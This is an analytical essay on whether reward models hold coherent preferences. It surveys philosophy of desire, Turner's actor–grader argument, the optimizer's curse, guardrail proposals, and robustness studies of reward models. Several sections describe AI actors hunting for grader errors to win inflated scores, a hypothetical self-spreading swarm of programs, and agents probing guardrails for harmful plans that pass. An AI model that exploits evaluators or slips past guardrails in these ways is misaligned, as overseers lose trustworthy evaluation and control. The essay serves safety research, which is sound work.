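A critic could reject the counterexample's first step, that a reward model has preferences. A reward model never chooses anything, so it may have none, and in that case it cannot show that coherent preferences can exist without goals.

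The answer depends on what "prefer" means. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four common uses. His dog prefers ground beef to dry food because it enjoys the beef more. Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another because she judged it better. Affirmative action involves racial preferences in the sense that it gives some applicants a better chance. A customer who tells a waiter she prefers the soup to the salad is choosing the soup. A reward model doesn't choose anything, and there is no reason to think it enjoys anything. Its scores come closest to Thatcher's kind of preference, a judgment that one option is better. Hausman argues that economists should usually use the word in this sense too, provided the judgment covers everything the person considers relevant.

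The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preferences as comparative evaluations, but it attributes them to an agent. Philosophers who think preferences are states of mind deny that machines have preferences, even if a machine's behavior looks like choice. Behaviorists identify preferences with patterns of choice, and a reward model makes no choices. Functionalists define preferences by the roles they play, such as evaluating options and motivating action. A reward model evaluates options but has no actions to motivate. On most of these accounts, the critic has a good case.

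The reward model still has an ordering, but an ordering can exist without preferences in the ordinary sense. According to the encyclopedia, people can use a preference relation to grade any property with the right structure. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference to length. He argued that numbers could not measure length if "longer than" were not transitive, and that "preferred to" should be transitive for the same reason. But length orders a pile of rods completely and transitively even though the rods don't want anything.

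The objection therefore changes the argument less than it may seem to. If a reward model has preferences, they are coherent even though it pursues no goal. If it has none, then a system can pass the formal tests without having preferences, and a researcher needs other evidence of preferences before inferring goals from a pass. The case for preferences is somewhat stronger for chat models. They answer "A" or "B" when asked, so someone who thinks preferences require choice could still credit them with preferences.

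### The Weather Watchers

Philosophers also disagree about whether wanting something requires any ability to act. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires, but their bodies make behavior impossible, and they are not even disposed to behave. If such creatures are possible, one of them could want sunshine all its life without ever acting to get it.

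The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), rules this out. In its usual version, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold a theory of this kind. According to *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post about their work, they reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires, because nobody can want something while thinking that no action of theirs could help bring it about.

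Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson with more ordinary cases. People want the past to have been different, or the sun to shine on a remote future date. In his main example, a man's close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right and understands what that would involve, so he wants the substance to be water. He cannot make it so, but his desire is as serious as his concern for his friend.

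If Strawson and Milligan are right, an inability to act does not by itself rule out desires, but this does not show that a reward model has any. Strawson ties desire to conscious pleasure and displeasure, and nothing known about reward models suggests that they feel either. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that a disposition to act cannot be the core of wanting, but finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that the only essential element of desire is wanting or liking something.

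The encyclopedia's entry on desire describes several other theories, and a scalar reward model does poorly on most of them:

| What it is to want something | How a scalar reward model compares |
|---|---|
| Being disposed to act so as to bring it about | It takes no actions |
| Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case | It shows no sign of feeling anything |
| Believing that it is good, or having it appear good | A high score is a little like an appearance of goodness, but it estimates what raters would choose |
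| Having one's attention keep returning to reasons for it | It keeps no memory from one text to the next |
| Using representations of it to drive reward-based learning | Its scores drive learning in the policy, while its own weights stay fixed |
| Having enough of these features together | It has one or two of them, and only in part |

The blog post on Döring and Eker takes a middle position. It allows that the Weather Watchers could have desires, but says that nobody would have a reason to credit them with any, because people use desires to explain what others do. The evidence about a reward model is better in one respect, since anyone can read its scores. But the network's computation already explains those scores, and a desire for good responses would add nothing to the explanation.

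Milligan, following Strawson, holds that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise, a pile of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone first assembled it into Milligan. By this reasoning, a reward model is not disposed to choose just because it would choose if a developer connected it to a program that picks the highest-scoring response. When a developer uses best-of-N, the whole system selects the response, and the reward model inside it computes the same scores as before.

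## The view that optimization, not agency, makes a ranking dangerous

Some researchers think the danger comes from the search for high-scoring responses, so asking whether the reward model has goals focuses on the wrong part of the system. A reward model's scores change nothing until some process looks for responses that score highly. That process may be a reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that keeps the best of N responses, or an agent choosing between plans. If it finds responses that the reward model badly overrates, people may be harmed even though the reward model has no goals.

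Coherence still matters on this view, but for the practical reason that it lets a program pick a best response. Under a complete and transitive ranking, any finite set of responses has at least one that no other beats. If a ranking goes in a circle, each response in the circle loses to another, and a program would need a further rule to choose among them. Giving each response a single score rules out such circles, which makes a reward model easy to optimize against whether or not it has goals.

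### Actors and graders

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a detailed version of the argument in 2022. He considered a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and train the actor until its only aim is to propose plans with high scores. Turner points out that this actor is looking for the highest-scoring plan, not trying to make diamonds. A plan can score highly because it would produce many diamonds or because the grader overestimates how many it would produce.

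The actor can exploit a grading rule without tampering with any equipment. For example, the rule could score a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would have rated it after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein now, but the actor could still look for a plan that he would have overrated.

Turner illustrates the problem with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well at school. "Value-child" cares about doing those things, while "evaluation-child" cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans, which he predicts using a mental model of her. At first the two behave alike. Then evaluation-child works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Once he is far more intelligent, he studies his model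 of her in detail and finds that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

### Why a wider search finds worse errors

Turner connects this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. If all plans are equally good and their rating errors follow a standard bell curve, the top-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, the top-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9.

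The curse does not always do harm. If the plans' true values and the rating errors follow bell curves with the same spread, the top-rated of 1,000 plans has a rating of about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 points is real quality and the rest is error. Whoever chose the plan will be disappointed, but it is still much better than a typical one.

Turner's conclusion depends on rare, very large errors, like the one evaluation-child found at the blackboard. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but has an enormous rating. Someone who compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan, while a program that compares three million has a 95% chance and will choose such a plan if it finds one. Searches over long plans can be far larger, since ten possible actions at each of 20 steps make 10^20 plans.

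A capable actor can also study the grader and look directly for its mistakes, instead of trying plans at random. For this reason, Turner rejects the common reply that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Checking may be easier when the plan's author wants it to work, but not when the author is trying to fool a fixed checker. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. These figures are his personal estimates, not experimental results.

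### Using an evaluator without being motivated by it

Turner calls someone a grader-optimizer only if the high rating is itself the goal. He does not object to evaluators in themselves. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an internal grader.

In another of his examples, Bill finds the windows of his workshop broken and his diamonds gone. He considers a few ways to get them back and picks one that seems promising. A plan that only seemed promising would be no use to him, because he wants the diamonds themselves. In a second version, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he benefits from errors in his own judgment and studies neuroscience to find better ways of deceiving himself.

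Turner makes the same distinction about training. Rewards change a policy's weights, but the resulting policy does not necessarily aim for high rewards. Whether it does is an empirical question, and his argument about motivated actors applies only to policies that do. However, reinforcement learning favors high-scoring responses whatever the policy aims for, and best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of N responses. Researchers have measured how real quality changes under both methods.

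### Whether developers can avoid the search

Turner concluded that developers should stop designing agents to seek high grades and instead try to make them care about diamonds directly. Rohin Shah replied that this leaves a similar problem. Any AI system useful enough to matter will carry out plans that some process has selected very strongly, so developers need a reason to expect that process to select for good outcomes. Value-child's mother still has to instill the right values, and she might instead produce a child who values difficult challenges, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward an AI for showing it, which would train the AI to make pictures.

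Turner thinks errors in an agent's values do less damage than errors in a grader. An agent with slightly wrong values has no reason to seek out situations where those values go wrong, whereas an actor that wants high grades looks for exactly the plans that the grader overrates. Shah was not persuaded, because an AI that valued pictures of diamonds would pursue pictures just as hard.

Shah also thinks a grader could be good enough without being perfect, as long as the actor cannot exploit its remaining errors. Developers could let the grader see the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. They could also design it to reject any plan that would search for the grader's weaknesses, or that would make the actor much more capable without improving the grader too. Another commenter suggested training many graders differently and favoring plans they agree on. Turner replied that the actor would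 still be trying to trick each of them.

A grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to every other plan can't be fooled, because it has no errors to exploit. Turner accepts this, but the grader's designers would already need to know the right plan. People train reward models to recognize good responses that they could not have listed in advance, and Turner expects errors when the models are used this way.

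Wei Dai, another commenter, worried that an AI that searches for the highest-rated of all plans might outcompete one that does not, so it would be better if safety did not require giving up the search. Turner answered that an exhaustive search is wasteful because the agent has to defend its own judgment against the misleading plans it generates. A sensible agent would foresee this and avoid those parts of the search. He said he usually considers three plans at most. Dai replied that people search far less widely than that exhaustive search would, yet still talk themselves into cults and harmful ideologies, and that a more capable AI might have to search at least as widely as a whole human society does.

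Developers can also limit the search by favoring high scores without always taking the highest. One commenter compared two ways of getting GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay in praise of a company. He expected ordinary sampling to give a reasonable essay, while a search for the top-scoring text might return the word "good" 600 times. The KL penalty in RLHF is a compromise of this kind. The policy that maximizes the usual objective gives each response a probability proportional to

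starting probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary responses score 0, while one piece of nonsense scores 10 by mistake and has a starting probability of one in a trillion. With β at 1, the optimized policy produces the nonsense about once in 45 million responses. With β at 0.25, it produces almost nothing else. The reward model and its mistake are the same in both cases.

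### A dangerous answer from a system that wants nothing

Turner's actor at least wants a high score. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by a writer known as Veedrac, is a story about a language model that has no wants and keeps no memory between questions. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model answers with a short program that would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it to write code for each one, and run all the code.

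The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. Or one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to organize them. A growing swarm of programs would then have spread to other computers, improved itself, and shut down its less organized branches, all to get more paperclips. The underlying model would have been no smarter. It suggested the program because training had made it good at answering questions, and the program was a good answer.

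Veedrac argues that forbidding agents would not remove the danger. In Veedrac's examples, a model told not to call itself suggests calling another model, and a model asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone. In the discussion that followed, Veedrac described agency as a way of using power, not as its source. The examples given were a dog, which is an agent but not very dangerous, and a nuclear weapon, which is highly optimized but not an agent. Veedrac accepted that optimization can be harmless when the target is narrow enough, such as a dumpling that must weigh exactly one kilogram.

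One critic replied that no reasonable definitions would make agency and optimization power independent, because real plans need constant adjustment and whoever carries one out has to keep thinking. Veedrac answered that the model in the story also works one step at a time, and that being able to produce a good next step is different from taking it. The critic also found the essay more like a story than an argument. The objection has some force because, as Veedrac acknowledges, the disaster happens only after the programs have become something like an agent. The story better supports the claim that a system without goals can produce a dangerous agent than the claim that agency does not matter.

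A scalar reward model only outputs scores, so it could not write the paperclip program. But it could score the program above the advice to buy paperclips online, and a best-of-N system would then return the program to the user.

### The case for keeping evaluators passive

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that it matters a great deal whether the evaluator has goals, even if the danger comes from the search. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals. It could help researchers and also act as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if the probability was too high.

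Bengio and colleagues hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. The Scientist AI they propose would have no goals and could do little except answer questions. It would keep no memory between questions, and its training would not depend on what its answers caused. They count a classifier trained with log likelihood as having no goals. The Bradley–Terry loss is also a negative log likelihood, so a scalar reward model trained with it would seem to qualify too, although it predicts what raters prefer rather than what is true.

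In a newer version of the proposal, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal safety argument. Training may not favor one version of the predictor over another because of what its answers would cause once people used them. Developers could not even choose between saved versions by checking which made smaller errors after release, since a predictor could reduce its errors by making the world more predictable. For a given kind of serious harm, they prove that

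P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favored some predictors over others. C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a working system.

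The bound covers harm that originates in the predictor, which is a different problem from Turner's. If a guardrail keeps blocking an agent's plans, the agent has a reason to look for harmful plans that the guardrail will pass. The 2026 paper's scope excludes deliberately misleading questions and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, but Turner doubts that even a somewhat smarter grader would be secure.

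*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail algorithm can block every program in a nontrivial class of dangerous ones without also blocking some safe programs. A guardrail could still be safe by blocking too much, and the theorem does not show how common its errors would be or how hard they would be for an agent to exploit. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments in which giving a model's predictions more influence over an agent's actions did not steadily improve safety. Constraining the agent with those predictions could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agent sometimes completed fewer tasks.

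Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI, a passive system, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a simple program carry out each answer. Even asking it for plans could bring back some of the risks of an agent, because choosing highly probable plans might resemble maximizing a reward. Like Turner, they warn in their 2025 paper that optimizing an imperfect measure too hard can backfire. They give the probably untrue example of a nail factory that had a quota for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

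Both sides therefore accept that a ranking does little harm on its own, and that its errors matter more the harder something searches for high scores. A ranking can still do some harm if people read it and act on it, just as an election forecast can affect how people vote. In best-of-N, the amount of search is N, the number of responses the program chooses from. When N is 1, the reward model's errors make no difference, because the program returns the only response it has.

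## How much coherence a reward model really has

A scalar reward model would do better than any chat model on the three coherence metrics Mazeika and colleagues used, because its scores predict every comparison it makes.

People usually expect more from coherent preferences than a complete ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should still prefer it when the menu describes both differently. They should value a coin flip between the two more than coffee and less than tea, and they should not turn down tea because it comes with a free biscuit. Ordinary reward model training doesn't enforce any of these properties.

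| Test | Scalar reward model | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Passes | Every text gets a number |
| Transitivity | Passes, with no cycles | Numbers have an order |
| Utility fit | Perfect | The scores are the utility function |
| Same ranking after rewording | Often fails | Several studies measured it |
| Gambles valued at the average of their outcomes | Unknown | None of the studies discussed here measured it |
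| Higher scores for plainly improved options | Mostly unknown, with some clear failures | A few related experiments |
| Meaningful ranking across prompts | No basis in the data | Raters compare answers to the same prompt |

### Rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. It uses 28 kinds of alteration that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or renaming program variables. The paper then measures how often seven leading scalar reward models still score the better response higher.

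Paraphrasing typically lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points. An eight-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork fell from 91% to 75%. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning. But a change in meaning cannot explain the drop when the researchers replaced ordinary letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. One model's accuracy fell from 90% to 51%, about the same as random guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct answers all appear in a box and the wrong ones all follow a heading. Swapping the two formats cut the Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Other changes, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, had little effect.

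In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models of several designs by changing the prompt in five ways and the responses in five ways. They measured the probability that each model gave to the better response, which can fall well before the ranking flips. On chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered this probability in 20 of the models, and translating the responses lowered it in 22. One of the models tested was the reward model that the Amazon team used for Rufus-Air. Noise in the prompt had little effect on it, but synonyms and translation reduced its confidence. The 26 models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

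How stable a reward model's preferences are depends on the questions as well as on the model. In the chat test by Zang and colleagues, none of the ten changes significantly lowered the score of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, but in the test by Wu and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered it from 83% to 68%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences remained stable under paraphrasing on its own items, where the better response meets a particular user's requirements and the worse one does not.

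A reward model's judgments also depend on the text around a response. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five models on everyday moral judgments, first with a generic yes-or-no question as the prompt and then with an instruction that suited the task. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 89% with the first prompt and from 96% to nearly 100% with the second. The second prompt gave the models more information, so the change was not purely one of wording, but a researcher who had used only the first would have drawn very different conclusions about the same models.

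None of these failures violates transitivity, because a reward model treats two wordings as separate options. Suppose response A scores 2.0, response B scores 1.0, and a paraphrase of A scores 0.8. The model ranks these three texts consistently. But if A and its paraphrase count as the same answer, the ranking contains a cycle, because that answer is both better and worse than B.

Developers can train for more stability. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the loss,

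α · (r(response) − r(paraphrase))²,

where α sets how heavily a difference between the two scores counts. On chat items, the average loss of accuracy across all the transformations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9. The penalty also helped with changes that were not paraphrases, although accuracy on the original chat items slipped from 93.6% to 90.5%. A test for completeness and transitivity would not register the improvement, since the model passed perfectly without the penalty.

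### Texts, not states of the world

Yudkowsky's pizza eater and Omohundro's traveling agent have preferences over things that happen to them, whereas a scalar reward model ranks strings of text. If a response includes the claim that a program works, the model receives that claim and perhaps the code, but not the result of running it.

*reWordBench* shows that comments alone can change which program a reward model prefers. Wu and colleagues took pairs of Python programs, one correct and one faulty, and added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one. Python ignores comments, so neither program's behavior changed. The seven scalar models had preferred the correct program 70% to 96% of the time, but with the comments added, they preferred it 10% to 56% of the time. In another test, the researchers pasted each program after the end of the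 other, where it would never run. The models then preferred the correct program at most half the time.

These are failures to score a plainly better option higher, but they are not a general test. A general test would take many responses, improve each in one respect while changing nothing else, and check that the score rises. None of the studies discussed here did this, and it is hard to do because people have to agree on what counts as an improvement. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example, using a model trained so that its scores for unfinished responses are consistent with its scores for finished ones. When the question was what the capital of Italy is, "Rome" scored highest, and adding the true statement that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score. Readers could disagree about whether the extra fact improves the answer or pads it.

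Reward models for robots come closer to ranking states of the world, because they score recordings of what a robot did. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) looked at 33 attempts in which the robot had completed none of its task. The best models scored 15% of these failures at least as high as the median successful attempt at the same task, and the worst models did so for 76%. Robot reward models are designed differently from the scalar models used for chat, but they have a similar limitation, since they rank recordings and a failure can look like a success.

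### Scores and gambles

To choose sensibly between gambles, an agent needs numbers whose differences reflect how much risk each outcome is worth. Differences between Bradley–Terry scores instead reflect how reliably raters choose one response over another.

Suppose 99% of people would choose $101 over $100, and 99% would choose $100 over nothing. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a score difference of 4.6, so if nothing scores 0, $100 scores 4.6 and $101 scores 9.2. For a program that maximized the average score, a coin flip between $101 and nothing would be as good as a certain $100, though hardly anyone would take the coin flip. The scores put the three sums in the right order and match the raters' choices, but none of those choices involved risk.

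A developer could collect comparisons between gambles, but the usual training data consist of responses to ordinary requests. A researcher could easily run a test like the one Mazeika and colleagues gave chat models, since it would only require scoring descriptions of the gambles and of each outcome.

### A free constant for every prompt

Each prompt can have its own added constant, as Zhao proved, because the training loss contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. Let x be a prompt and c(x) any number that depends only on the prompt, and define new scores

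r′(x, response) = r(x, response) + c(x).

For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

because c(x) cancels. The old and new scores therefore have exactly the same loss. In the earlier example about candle wax, the digression on the history of candles scored −0.5. Suppose the best answer to a question about boiling eggs scores 3.0. Adding 100 to every answer about wax changes none of the predictions about raters, but the digression now outranks the best answer about eggs by 96.5 points.

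*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses, scores that fit the raters' choice probabilities exactly are unique except for one constant added to all of them. Ordinary reward model data has no comparisons between responses to different prompts. The responses therefore fall into separate groups, at least one per prompt, and each group has its own free constant. InstructGPT's reward model data covered 33,000 prompts, so the comparisons left at least 33,000 constants undetermined.

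The data may not even link all the responses to a single prompt. If four responses are compared only as two separate pairs, the data do not determine how the responses in one pair rank against those in the other. The network sets these rankings, and the constant offsets between prompts, by generalizing from similar texts, but no rater has checked the results.

The constants make no difference to the usual ways of using a reward model. Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, which share the same constant. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the constant scales e^(r/β) by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the best policy's probabilities. The constants matter when scores are compared across prompts. A developer who kept the highest-scoring tenth of a large dataset would partly be selecting prompts with large constants.

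Sun and colleagues propose asking raters to compare responses to different prompts, which would link the separate rankings for each prompt. Their main reason is that such responses tend to differ more in quality, and raters make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In a worked example with bell-shaped distributions, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. However, the raters would have to decide whether a good answer about wax is better than a good answer about eggs, a choice no user faces.

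### An order that is not in the data

Even for a single prompt, the raters' choices may contain no overall order for the model to learn. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first response. Odds of 2 to 1 give 0.693. Going once round the circle, the three log-odds add up to 2.08. But for any three scores,

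(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

No scores can represent these raters. Xing proves that exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

If raters judge each pair equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three do equally well overall. The model predicts an even split in every pair, although the raters split 2 to 1 each time. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that could represent the cycle would get 0.637. In practice, a network also trained on thousands of other responses will probably give the three slightly different scores, and a coherence test would then record a strict, transitive preference that the raters do not have.

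A scalar reward can also get the order wrong even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Xing studies raters who notice some differences more easily than others. In one of his examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over each of the others only about 60% of the time, because A's advantages take effort to see. They choose B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious. If each pair gets 100 votes, A wins 120 of its 200 and B wins 128. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks B first, although most raters correctly prefer A to B, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix the error.

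Cycles do occur in real data, but their effect may be small. Xing analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, he had about 15,000 votes on 32 chatbots. He split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total (measured by squared size), while chance alone would produce about 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. A single score per chatbot therefore cannot fully explain the votes. But using scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that was noise. The evidence for cycles weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also compare whole chatbots across many prompts, so the data can't be used to measure how often raters have cyclic preferences among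 responses to one prompt.

### Preference models that allow cycles

Models that read two responses together can represent preference cycles. But *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models' answers may depend on which response comes first, and that comparing every pair among K responses takes on the order of K² runs.

The design that Zhang and colleagues propose gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, A gets the pair (a₁, a₂) and B gets (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that raters prefer A to B are

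a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If both numbers can vary, each response is a point on a plane, and the formula depends on the angle between the points as seen from the center. Three points spaced evenly around a circle each beat the next by the same amount, and a radius of about 0.89 reproduces the 2 to 1 cycle. The model still processes each response only once.

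Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench. A developer who uses it is no longer guaranteed a best response, but can instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy plays each move a third of the time.

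If the raters' preferences are circular, a preference model that represents them accurately will fail a test for transitivity. A scalar reward model trained on the same votes will pass, because it cannot represent circular preferences.

### What reward models favor

A coherence score also doesn't show which responses a model ranks highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

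One developer had trained two of these models. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It also gave a high score to "sonder", an invented word for realizing that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mainly in rejected responses in the training data, so training against harmful text taught the models to give low scores to the groups themselves.

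The printed scores move in steps, about a sixteenth of a point near −10, so many unrelated tokens tie exactly. These ties come from rounding and are not the preferential gaps Thornley describes, but they mean a very small improvement may not change the score.

The researchers also asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the scores for "worst" were not just the reverse of the scores for "best". In nine of the ten models, the scores for "best" distinguished more sharply among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal individually. People show a similar pattern when they choose a holiday and when they choose which one to cancel. Because raters usually say which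 response is better, Christian and colleagues worry that reward models may be least able to distinguish among bad responses, where safety depends on doing so.

Common words also tended to score higher. With each word's pleasantness controlled for, this still held in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

The human comparison came from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things with Wikipedia pages. The visitors ranked the universe first, while the models put it 320th on average. Five models ranked unconditional love first, one ranked the sports bra first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, which means that they put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order. A model and the visitors agreed on about 65% of pairs. The visitors were not a representative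 sample, so the gap between them and the models is hard to interpret. The disagreement among the models is clearer evidence, since all ten rankings are complete and transitive.

Part of that disagreement comes from the language models on which developers build reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". When the question was positive, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. When it was negative, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, five of a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring tokens concerned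 communion and none concerned agency. For a Llama model, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

Different training data could have caused this, so the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both after that many. Two reward models from another team had a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model. The same leaning appears in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models give to these words before any reward training.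 A reward model's ranking therefore depends on the text its base model learned from as well as on the raters' choices.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by −1 would put the slurs at the top and "LOVE" at the bottom. The reversed rankings would be just as complete, transitive, easy to fit with a utility function, and stable under rewording. Only the table's test for plainly improved options would reliably reveal the change, because only that test requires someone to say which responses are better.

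## Whether coherence scores predict what language models do

A scalar reward model can't act on its ranking. Chat models also produce orderly rankings when researchers ask them to compare outcomes, and they can act on these rankings by giving advice, picking tasks, refusing requests and using software tools. In 2026 several groups tested whether the rankings predict this behavior, and their results seem to conflict.

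Whether coherence scores predict what a model does depends largely on which behavior researchers measure. A stated choice is a model's answer when asked which of two outcomes it prefers, as in *Utility Engineering*. In a performed choice, the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. Effort is how well or how persistently a model works once it has a task. These three behaviors can differ in people too. Someone may say they prefer opera to football, spend every Saturday at football matches, and work equally hard whether their employer sponsors opera or football.

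### Stated choices on a ladder

A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on chat models. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one feature, such as the severity of a recession. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder. GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order, and the researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

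They then compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. For each ladder and fixed outcome, this gives a curve showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

On average, 59.5% of the curves passed. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered:

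| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

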